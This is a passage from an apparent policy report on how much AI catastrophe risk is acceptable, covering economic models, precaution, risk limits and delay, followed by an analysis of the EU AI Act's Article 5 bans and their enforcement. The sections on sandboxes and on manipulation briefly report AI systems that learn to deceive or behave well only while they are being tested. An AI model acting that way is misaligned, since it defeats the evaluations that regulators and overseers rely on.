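A one-off improvement in safeguards delays the stopping date by less the faster the hazard grows. A tenfold improvement delays it by 40 months if the hazard doubles every year, but by only ten months if it doubles every three months. Steady improvement works better because it slows the hazard's growth. If rising capability doubles the hazard every six months while better safeguards halve it every twelve, the hazard still doubles every year, but the stopping date moves from 24 months to 49. If safeguards improve as fast as capability raises the hazard, the hazard stops growing and the stopping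 date never arrives.

Stronger safeguards do not make society safer overall if the policymaker waits until the break-even date to stop development. With a doubling time of twelve months, the total chance of catastrophe before that date is about 2.2%. With safeguards ten times as strong, it is about 2.4%, because development continues for 40 months longer. Better safeguards reduce total risk only if the policymaker stops before the break-even date.

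The stopping date also depends heavily on the starting hazard. If the hazard starts at 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the date in the last row comes after 9 months instead of 49. The record so far is too short to tell which figure is right.

Stopping too late is worse than stopping too early. If the hazard doubles every twelve months, stopping a year too early forgoes a net benefit worth 2.8% of consumption from then on. Stopping a year too late causes a net loss of 4.4%, because the hazard keeps doubling while the benefit does not. A policymaker who is unsure of the right date should therefore lean towards stopping early.

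The calculation assumes that the hazard disappears when development stops. Stopping does remove the danger of training a more capable model, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also counts the danger of running existing models, which a halt does not remove.

### Why economic models disagree about acceptable risk

How much extinction risk a richer future can justify depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. Economists model this gain with a utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing. Its key parameter is risk aversion, which sets how quickly the wellbeing added by extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. When risk aversion is exactly 1, the function is a logarithm, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and wellbeing has no upper bound.

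When risk aversion is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling. At 1.5, for example, utility can be written as 2 × (1 − 1/√*c*), where *c* is consumption and death counts as zero. A person with a consumption of 16 has a utility of 1.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 2. For this person, no increase in wealth can justify a risk of death above 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so as *W* grows without bound, *V*/*W* shrinks towards zero and the break-even risk approaches 100%.

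Jones shows how much the decision depends on risk aversion. Suppose AI brings 10% growth a year and a 1% annual chance of extinction, a figure Jones made up for illustration. With log utility, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a one in three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk. If the annual chance of extinction is 2%, society should not start, even with log utility, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%.

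Jones also considers a single gamble, in which all the extinction risk comes at the moment society adopts the AI. With risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. It rises only to 7.1% if the AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once, but to 29% if the AI brings 10% growth and also halves the ordinary death rate. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money, and fewer deaths from disease can directly offset a risk of death from AI.

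Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people. In their main case, risk aversion is 1.5, future wellbeing is discounted by 3% a year, and the AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. They find that society should build it only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. With the other settings unchanged, the limit rises to 45% under log utility (risk aversion of 1), and with risk aversion of 0.7 society should accept any risk short of certain extinction.

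| Source | Growth with AI | Risk aversion | Highest acceptable one-off extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10% | 1.01 (almost log) | 35% |
| Jones | 10% | 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones, if AI also halves mortality | 10% | 2 | 29% |
| Jones | 10% | 3 | 1.9% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% | 1 (log) | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% | 1.5 | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% | 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer risk aversion above 1 because most studies of individuals' behaviour find it. Their limits are much lower than Jones's partly because their model also places a higher value on life. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is barely worth living. With risk aversion of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, Growiec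 and Prettner's formula gives a limit of about 16% instead of 0.28%. A government that cited the 0.28% limit would need to defend valuing a year of life at 430 years of consumption, as well as the risk aversion.

They also calculate how much society should pay to remove the risk if it cannot stop the AI. Here they use log utility, which makes society more tolerant of risk. A society facing a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later should still give up at least 10% of its consumption every year. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the figure is 25%. When consumption grows by 30% a year, giving up a quarter of it leaves society only about a year behind where it would have been. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, society should give up 87.5%, which would put it about seven years behind.

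These results support accepting years of delay if the delay would remove a large risk. They are less useful for deciding how much to spend on safety research, because nobody knows how much risk a given amount of research would remove. Growiec and Prettner nevertheless conclude that current spending is far too low, and their case is strong because they estimate that spending at close to zero percent of world consumption.

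### What delay costs people now alive

In both economic models, people can refuse the gamble and carry on safely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects that everyone alive today will die anyway without major advances in medicine. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might provide those advances, so Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and delaying superintelligence means failing to prevent some of those deaths.

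Bostrom starts with a break-even calculation that counts only the remaining years of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence, but Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would therefore increase life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

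The 97% figure depends heavily on years of life in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today and 40 expected years are worth about 18, so the break-even risk falls to 44%. Bostrom also considers people who value each additional year less than the one before, which lowers the break-even risk too.

Society can also delay a launch rather than launch immediately or never. If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting makes an AI catastrophe less likely, but people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for a range of assumptions. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its level each year, the best delay is about eight months without discounting and 2.6 years with a 3% discount rate. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same pace, the best delays are 9.4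 and 11.3 years. If it stays at 50%, launching immediately is best without discounting, and never launching is best with a 3% rate.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths from its first day, delaying it by a year saves lives only if the delay reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If it would prevent a tenth of them in that year, the threshold falls to about 0.08 points. New treatments need trials and factories, as Bostrom acknowledges for the medical benefits of less advanced AI, so the lower figure may be more realistic for the first few years.

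Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. Including them changes the result, because extinction would also prevent every later life. This favours caution in the simplest case, but not always. In Jones's model, if AI makes people richer but does not help them live longer, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero. If AI also halves mortality, a very low discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because people die less often while the birth rate stays the same, so many more people are alive in later centuries.

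Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Other critics point out that people care about more than their own remaining years. Many parents would refuse a gamble that offered them centuries of life but might kill their children. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that counting only the interests of existing people is not necessarily correct, but may be part of a better approach. In the paper, he also warns that a badly designed pause could shift development to less careful developers, and he makes no policy recommendation. The paper's most useful point for deciding whether to restrict AI is that delay also harms people, and policymakers have to count those harms.

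### Precaution and fixed limits

Precaution and fixed limits don't require putting a value on the benefits. A well-known 2023 open letter urged developers, as a precaution, to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for safety protocols that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" (quoted in Gans, 2024, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*).

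Precaution works best when the possible loss is permanent and the benefit is small. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The model is slightly cheaper to run than existing ones, but nobody has tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If publication would improve the future by 0.1%, a risk of only about 0.1% of losing that future entirely would cancel the benefit. A regulator can be fairly sure that an untested model might exceed that risk, and can refuse permission without an exact estimate.

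A precautionary rule gives no clear answer when refusing a model could also be disastrous. If a new model might help to stop a pandemic but might also cause one, the rule could forbid both using it and withholding it. The rule also requires a standard of proof, so regulators still have to choose a probability, which the rule was meant to avoid. A regulator who accepts 99% confidence that a system is safe accepts a 1% chance that it isn't. Requiring certainty would rule out every general-purpose model, because no developer can test every possible use.

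A fixed limit puts an explicit number on the highest acceptable risk. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power already use such limits. The limit applies equally to all developers, and none of them can justify a higher risk by promising greater benefits. For some dangers the limit is zero. Jackson and colleagues cite the international bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat certain risks as intolerable rather than as something to manage.

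To apply a limit above zero, somebody has to estimate the risk. According to Jackson and colleagues, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, both call for assessments of large-scale risks but leave most of the method undefined. If one assessor estimates a risk of 0.1% and another 5%, a limit of 1% does not determine whether the developer may proceed. Developers would also have an incentive to hire the more optimistic assessor.

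A limit on risk has to cover the whole industry over a stated period. Otherwise, even with precise estimates, a government could approve every company and still accept a total risk that it would have rejected. An example in one of the AI Futures Project's proposals would allow each frontier company a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. Over a year, this adds up to a risk of about 11% for one company and about 45% for five companies that all reach the limit, if their risks are independent.

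A limit can also block a model that is clearly worth building. With a limit of 0.1%, a regulator would have to refuse a model with a 0.2% risk, even if it would raise the value of the future from 100 points to 125. Refusing it would lose almost 25 points of value on average. Before adopting a strict limit, a policymaker has to decide whether to accept such losses in return for a rule that is harder to manipulate.

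### Waiting when a loss is permanent

A model can pass the break-even test and still be worth postponing. In the opening example, building immediately is worth 112.5 points on average. Suppose instead that the developer first spends a year on a safety test that reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous. There is a 90% chance that the model is safe and the world gets 125 points, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case the developer abandons it and the world keeps its 100. The average is 122.5 points, so the safety test is worth doing unless the delay loses more than 10 points. If the test detects only half of dangerous models, the average falls to 117.5. If it detects none, the average is 112.5, the same as building immediately, so the delay gains nothing.

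A policymaker who weighs expected value can still choose to wait, provided that waiting is one of the options compared. Waiting makes sense if time and research will reveal the danger. But it is hard to know whether they will, and if only widespread use reveals the danger, a pause will end with no more information than when it began.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time. The best policy is then to introduce the technology slowly at first and faster later. In the published version, faster improvement in the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. The benefits grow faster, but so does the damage that an early mistake could cause.

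Gans assumes the opposite, that only use reveals harm. In a two-period example, a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period but does damage of 10 per period if it is harmful. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first, and full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful. Without learning, society should adopt the technology if the chance of harm is below 10%. If society can withdraw the technology after the first period, it should adopt it fully at any chance of harm up to 17% (after correcting a sign in one of Gans's formulas), because the trial shows whether to continue. If adoption is permanent, the limit for full adoption falls to 5.5%.

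It can therefore be right to introduce a technology faster or more slowly than a simple comparison of benefit and harm suggests, depending on whether society can reverse the decision. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. The argument is much more convincing for these than for extinction, because nobody would be left to use what was learned.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company knows at least as much about its technology as the regulator does, but it may gain more than society from success or suffer less from failure. They prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on how far the company can scale up the technology in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company may go more slowly than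 the cap. Because it is at least as keen to expand as society is, it will do so only with good reason, and going slowly keeps open the option of stopping.

The speed limit also suits a regulator whose verdicts quickly go out of date. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, it is the only one that a regulator will never have a reason to abandon later. By contrast, a regulator who receives good news halfway through a fixed multi-year pause will want to end it. But the model assumes that the regulator can measure a technology's scale and enforce a cap on it, and general-purpose AI has no agreed measure of scale.

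Testing a system on a small scale is a milder way to learn. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a trial in a controlled setting, known as a sandbox. After the trial, the regulator decides whether to release the system or withdraw it. They find that taxing expected harm works less well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. A sandbox can show how a tutoring system treats pupils, but it gives less assurance about an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

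### Whose values set the acceptable risk

Better evidence would narrow the estimates of *p*, but it would not settle how much risk aversion to assume, how much weight to give future generations, or whether a longer life for some can justify a risk to everyone. The risk it is rational to accept also depends on a person's circumstances. In Jones's model with risk aversion of 2 and AI growth of 10%, an American with average consumption of $40,000 should accept a hazard of up to 1.7% a year. The limit is 4% for someone who consumes $20,000 and 0.8% for someone who consumes $80,000. The poorer person has more to gain from growth, but only if the gains reach them.

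Bostrom also argues that people who are old or seriously ill should, out of self-interest, prefer an earlier launch, because they may not live to see a later one. Young people have more time to wait for a safer system. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst-off would usually favour an earlier launch too. But a sick person may have little reason to support a long-term gamble if governments could save more lives by paying for existing treatments.

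Growiec and Prettner also warn that the decision may rest with a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusual willingness to take risks. These people may also feel forced to gamble by competition. Society could then accept a risk that most of its members would refuse.

The public appears to be more cautious. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting technological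 innovation. People under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. This fits Bostrom's argument, but worries about jobs could also explain the difference.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, because most see a need to compete with China and hope for medical breakthroughs. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress, but they were divided over whether Congress, the states or the industry should be in charge. These views fit a limit on the pace of development better than a ban or a lack of restrictions.

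Policymakers cannot use polls to set the acceptable level of risk, however. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of their job, their electricity bill or the end of the world, and few people have considered whether they would accept a 0.3% chance of extinction in return for rapid growth. The polls also cover only Americans, while a catastrophe could kill people everywhere. A legislature can at least choose openly by writing a limit into law, so that voters can see the number and object to it. If an agency instead relies on an economic model, few voters would notice a change in the model's assumed risk aversion from 1.5 to 1, which can raise the acceptable risk of extinction from 0.28% to 45%.

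## Prohibiting uses: the list in Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists AI practices that companies and public bodies may not carry out in the European Union. It does not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or require anyone to calculate benefits. Eight practices became illegal on 2 February 2025, and two more, both concerning sexual images, followed on 2 December 2026. A company that breaks these bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

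The bans are the strictest of the Act's four levels. The next level covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, which are legal if they meet requirements like human oversight and good data. Some other systems, including chatbots, mainly have to be identified as AI. The rest face no requirements under this scheme.

### Practices rather than technologies

Article 5 bans particular uses of AI and leaves the technology legal. For example, a call centre in the EU may not use AI to detect anger in its employees' voices, but this ban does not stop it from using the same software on its customers. For each of the original eight prohibited practices, the table gives one example that the ban covers and one that it does not. All but the last pair come from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation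 (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), published two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

| Practice | Illegal | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulation | A wellness chatbot pushes users into dangerous exercise | A chatbot uses subliminal cues to help smokers quit |
| (b) Exploiting vulnerabilities | A toy rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects | A game helps children learn |
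| (c) Social scoring | A welfare agency rates fraud risk by the nationality of a claimant's spouse | A lender rates applicants by income and debts |
| (d) Predicting crime | Police rate people's terrorism risk by age, nationality and type of car | Police rate districts by past burglaries |
| (e) Scraping faces | Software collects every face it finds on social media for a recognition database | Software searches the internet for one wanted criminal |
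| (f) Reading emotions | A supermarket tracks whether its employees look happy | A music service picks songs to suit a listener's mood |
| (g) Sorting people by body data | A platform guesses users' politics from their photos and sends them political messages | A shop's filter reads a customer's face to preview a product |
| (h) Live facial recognition | Police scan a street for shoplifters | Police scan a street for an abducted child, with a judge's approval |

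Most of the bans cover three acts. "Placing on the market" means offering a system in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether for money or free. An American company does this when it opens a website's AI features to European customers. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer for its first use, or starting to use one's own system. A public authority that builds and runs its own fraud-scoring software does this without selling anything. The Act does not define "use", but the Commission takes it to cover how a system is used at any point afterwards, including misuse the provider could not have foreseen. An employer who uses AI to read employees' emotions breaks the law whether or not the provider's terms forbid it.

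Because the Act also bans placing these systems on the market and putting them into service, an authority can in principle stop a product before it hurts anyone. This partly answers the objection by Schwab and colleagues that limits on use take effect only after harm has occurred. Live facial recognition is the exception, because the Act bans only its use. García Majado, in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, finds no clear reason for this leniency. One possible reason is that police may lawfully use such systems in some cases, so someone has to be able to sell them.

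### Manipulation and exploitation

To prove illegal manipulation, an authority has to show that a system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also has to show that these techniques seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they did something they would not otherwise have done. Finally, it has to show that what they did caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

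The ban on manipulative AI can apply even if nobody intended the harm or the manipulation. The European Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. One example is a system that detects when it is being tested, behaves well, and resumes its bad behaviour afterwards. Such a system may be illegal if it is likely to cause significant harm.

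The requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday manipulation. The Act does not define significant harm, so the Commission suggests looking at how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Minor injuries such as a few bruises are usually not significant, but encouraging someone to commit suicide meets the requirement. A companion app may imitate human emotions to keep its users engaged, as long as it is not likely to cause serious harm or an unhealthy dependence. Security trainers may send employees fake phishing messages, because these deceive employees without doing them significant harm.

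If a chatbot gives false information by mistake, the Commission would not normally treat this as illegal deception when the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. A provider is also not responsible for harm caused by events in a user's life that it could not reasonably have foreseen. Ordinary advertising remains legal, as does persuasion that is open about its aims and leaves people free to decide.

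The ban on exploitation protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The authority still has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision. Lawmakers assumed that these people are already less able to protect themselves.

Deliberately advertising ruinous loans in poor postcodes can therefore be illegal. A bank may still consider a customer's age or finances to protect the customer, if it follows financial law. A system that disadvantages poor people by accident, because of biased data, does not automatically break the ban. But a provider may break it by failing to correct unlawful discrimination that it knows about and knows is likely to cause serious harm. Loneliness does not count as a specific social situation, because anyone can experience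 it. To be prohibited, an app that exploits lonely people would have to fall under the manipulation ban instead.

### Social scoring and predicting crime

Social scoring means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics. Article 5 bans it only if the rating leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. For example, a city could not withdraw benefits from residents because they returned library books late. The ban covers both governments and private companies. It can apply even when a human makes the final decision, if the AI's score plays a large enough part.

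In one of the European Commission's examples, a tax authority's system rates parents' risk of fraud by criteria such as low income and dual nationality. The authority stops many families' benefits and demands repayment, which drives them into debt. The Commission compares this example to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. By contrast, an insurer may charge a driver more after a device in the car records speeding, if the increase is proportionate. The data and the penalty both concern driving. When a regulator investigates, the provider and deployer have to show that their scoring is justified.

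The ban on crime prediction covers only systems that estimate a particular person's risk of committing a crime based *solely* on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. For example, if two suspects have discussed buying guns in an online chat group, software may combine that evidence with records of where their cars have been. The Commission also accepts a tool that helps a judge decide whether to detain an accused person before trial.

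Police could try to evade the word "solely" by adding one trivial fact to a profile, so the Commission says that any additional elements must be real, substantial and meaningful. Predictions about places are legal, but software that uses a neighbourhood's crime rate to rate someone who lives there is rating a person. The ban does not cover predictions about companies and other organisations, or about minor administrative offences. A business may also screen its customers for fraud to protect its own interests, as long as it is not doing police work or carrying out a legal duty to predict crimes.

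### Faces, emotions and sensitive categories

The ban on scraping covers AI tools that build or expand facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The authority does not have to prove that anyone suffered harm, and the ban has no exceptions. It does not cover voice recordings or collections of faces that developers use to train image generators without identifying anyone. A company that finished its database before February 2025 and no longer expands it this way has to comply only with data protection law.

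The ban on emotion recognition applies to workplaces and educational institutions, including job interviews and admission tests. It covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm. Software that detects an angry tone in the text of an email is therefore outside the ban. A camera that counts smiles is also outside it, unless the system infers that the person is happy. Fatigue counts as a physical state rather than an emotion, so a system may warn a truck driver who is falling asleep.

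The ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the European Commission reads narrowly. An employer may use emotion recognition to help an autistic employee, but not to monitor a whole office for burnout. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not justify reading employees' emotions.

The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that use a person's body data to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not cover age or sex, so a display may choose advertisements by a passer-by's apparent age without breaching this ban. Developers may label lawfully acquired images, for instance to check that a dataset includes people of different skin colours. The definition of biometric categorisation also excludes features that are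 technically necessary to another service, such as a filter on a social network.

Live facial recognition is the best-known case of what the Act calls real-time remote biometric identification. The ban applies to law enforcement in places open to the public. It has three exceptions:

- searching for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
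- finding suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police normally need approval in advance from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. Each country has to pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, so a country that passes none keeps a complete ban.

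### Why lawmakers chose these practices

The list rests on fundamental rights, such as privacy, dignity, equality and the presumption of innocence. García Majado describes it as a presumption that nobody can rebut, because the legislature decided in advance that these practices have no acceptable use. A city therefore cannot defend illegal social scoring by proving that it saves money. Under such a rule, authorities do not have to estimate probabilities on which experts disagree, but the listed practices are not necessarily the most harmful.

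Applying the definitions still requires some weighing. An authority must decide whether harm is "significant" or a penalty "disproportionate". The Commission accepts a chatbot that helps people quit smoking partly because better health outweighs the temporary discomfort. Of the eight bans, the one on scraping is closest to a red line, since it requires no proof of harm and has no exceptions.

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 banned four uses of AI: subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live facial recognition by police. According to García Majado, the European Parliament proposed adding bans on crime prediction, facial databases, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation in June 2023, and the final Act includes these in weaker forms. Lawmakers also extended the manipulation ban to techniques that people notice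 but cannot resist, and the social scoring ban to private companies.

Most of the thinking behind the list predates ChatGPT, which had been available for just over six months when Parliament voted. European data protection authorities had recommended additional bans in June 2021, when few people had used a general-purpose model. The eight prohibited practices reflect concerns at the time about surveillance, manipulation and unfair treatment. The list does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI.

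Lawmakers dealt with general-purpose models separately. The 2021 proposal regulated systems mainly by their intended purpose and had no specific rules for such models. In November 2021 the Council, which represents national governments, drafted a compromise text under which placing a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch, the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. Parliament then proposed duties for "foundation models", the models behind such systems. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules and preferred codes of conduct.

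In December 2023, the negotiators agreed to give general-purpose models their own chapter, with extra duties for the most advanced. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could fully enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Article 5 remained a list of prohibited practices, and it also applies to general-purpose systems.

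### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to AI that people supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose rather than the type of organisation, so it covers a private contractor that runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency but not an army that lends its system to the police for ordinary crime. A company that sells one system for both exempt and non-exempt purposes has to comply with the Act. The European Commission says governments cannot escape EU law simply by calling something national security, but the exemption still frees some of the most powerful users of surveillance technology from the bans.

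Research and development before a system reaches the market is also exempt. A company may build a manipulative chatbot in its laboratory to study how manipulation works. The exemption ends when testing moves into the real world, so a city cannot test live facial recognition on volunteers at a carnival without following the rules for such tests. This is the most important exemption for a policymaker worried about the danger of creating a capability, because Article 5 does not stop a developer from training a more powerful model.

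People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have a deployer's duties. Someone can put facial recognition on their own front door, but the company that sold it remains responsible for the product. The Commission does not regard crime as a purely personal activity, so someone who uses AI at home to commit fraud cannot rely on this exemption. Article 5 also applies to systems released under free and open-source licences.

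The Act also has geographical limits. García Majado concludes that the Act does not ban exporting systems that would be illegal inside the EU. Foreign police forces that cooperate with European ones are exempt if their country adequately protects fundamental rights. Ireland and Denmark can opt out of some of the rules for police under older agreements on EU justice policy.

### How the list changes

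WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) explains that Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list needs changing and to report to lawmakers. The Commission cannot add or remove a ban without new legislation approved by Parliament and the Council. It can amend the list of high-risk uses by a faster procedure, unless Parliament or the Council objects. This difference is reasonable, because a ban restricts people more than requirements do, but it makes the bans, the strictest part of the Act, the slowest to change.

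The two bans added in 2026 show how long a change can take even under favourable conditions. In January the Commission opened an investigation into X after its AI tool Grok produced sexualised images of real people. A package of amendments to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, was already under negotiation. Its original draft did not change Article 5, but several governments and political groups in Parliament proposed new bans. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the package entered into force on 27 July and the bans applied from 2 December.

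The new bans therefore took effect a little over ten months after the investigation began, even though a suitable bill was already in progress. At the average rate since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 12 points over a period that long. The original bans took almost four years from proposal to application. The Commission can revise its guidelines much faster, but they only interpret the list and cannot add to it.

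### Enforcement

National authorities enforce the bans for most AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces them for the EU's own institutions. Anyone with reason to suspect a violation can complain. If a case affects several countries, the authorities consult one another and the Commission can decide whether the practice is illegal. EU institutions can be fined at most €1.5 million, and each country decides how far it can fine its own public bodies. These rules on fines matter because several of the bans mainly concern police forces and welfare agencies, for which a fine based on turnover means little.

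The bans applied for six months before member states had to appoint authorities to enforce them, by 2 August 2025. Many states have divided the work among several authorities. In France, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the data protection authority handles crime prediction, scraping, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and live facial recognition, while the audiovisual regulator and the consumer protection agency handle manipulation and exploitation.

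In February 2026 Ireland published a bill that would split enforcement between several bodies, including its central bank, workplace commission, media regulator and data protection authority. A company that sells one product across the EU may therefore face regulators with different expertise and priorities in each country. Using specialists also has an advantage, since a workplace inspector probably understands employee monitoring better than a new AI agency would.

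By February 2026, a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced a case under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Some companies may have dropped illegal products, and few governments or companies had openly run the worst practices on the list before the bans. But authorities may also have been unprepared, or violations may have gone unnoticed, so the lack of cases does not show whether the bans have worked. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which products companies withdrew or changed because of the bans.

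Authorities may also prefer laws they know better. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Data protection authorities had acted against some of the practices in Article 5 before the AI Act existed. For practices that were already illegal, the Act adds a higher maximum fine and the power to stop a product from entering the market.

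### Are the exceptions too wide?

Some critics think that lawmakers gave good reasons for broad bans and then passed narrow ones. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers explain that emotion recognition is unreliable and that employees and students have little power to refuse it. García Majado points out that it is just as unreliable outside workplaces and schools, and that a migrant facing a border guard has even less power than an employee. Parliament wanted the ban to cover border control and policing, but the final text leaves them out. Lawmakers also warn in the preamble that live facial recognition makes people feel constantly watched, yet the ban on it does not apply to a private company that scans visitors to its shopping centre.

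Parliament also failed to secure a complete ban on live facial recognition in public and a requirement that police get a judge's approval before identifying people in recorded footage. It wanted the ban on crime prediction to cover predictions based on past criminal behaviour and a person's location, but a weaker version passed. García Majado attributes this to the interests of governments whose police already used such tools.

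García Majado also presents the case for restraint. More bans do not necessarily protect rights better, because AI can help people exercise their rights, for example by making art, and can improve public safety and healthcare. Defenders can add that practices outside the bans are usually still regulated. The European Commission notes that most systems exempted from a ban count as high-risk, and that data protection, consumer and discrimination law still apply. A shop that secretly reads customers' emotions to charge them more could also break the manipulation ban if it does significant harm.

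This reply is weaker than it was when the Act passed, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 5 does not ban emotion recognition at a border, and until that date the Act's requirements for testing and human oversight do not apply to it either. Other laws still apply, but lawmakers narrowed the bans on the understanding that the high-risk rules would cover the remaining cases.

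### Are the terms too vague?

The Act does not define "subliminal techniques", "manipulative techniques", "vulnerabilities" or "significant harm", although large fines can depend on these terms. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission counts some in-house development as putting a system into service, while the Act exempts development before a system is put into service. A company that tests a tool on its own employees may not know which rule applies. The Forum also asks what happens if data protection law permits a practice that Article 5 bans, since the Act provides that it does not affect data protection law. The simplest answer is that permission under one law is no defence under another, but no court has confirmed this for Article 5.

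One defence of the broad terms is that precise ones would go out of date or invite evasion. For example, a ban on flashing hidden images in videos would miss a chatbot that manipulates people through conversation. Some of the terms also have precedents, such as the test for distorted behaviour, which resembles one in a 2005 EU consumer law that courts have interpreted many times. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also emphasises that authorities have to assess each case individually.

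The Commission's guidelines give well over a hundred examples, which help a company whose product closely resembles one of them. The guidelines also say that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, yet they read "emotions" and "workplace" broadly and the medical and safety exception narrowly, which widens the ban on emotion recognition. A company whose product isn't close to any example has to guess how a court would rule, and a cautious one may give up a legal and useful product rather than risk a fine of up to 7% of its turnover.

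## Applying a use prohibition to a general-purpose system

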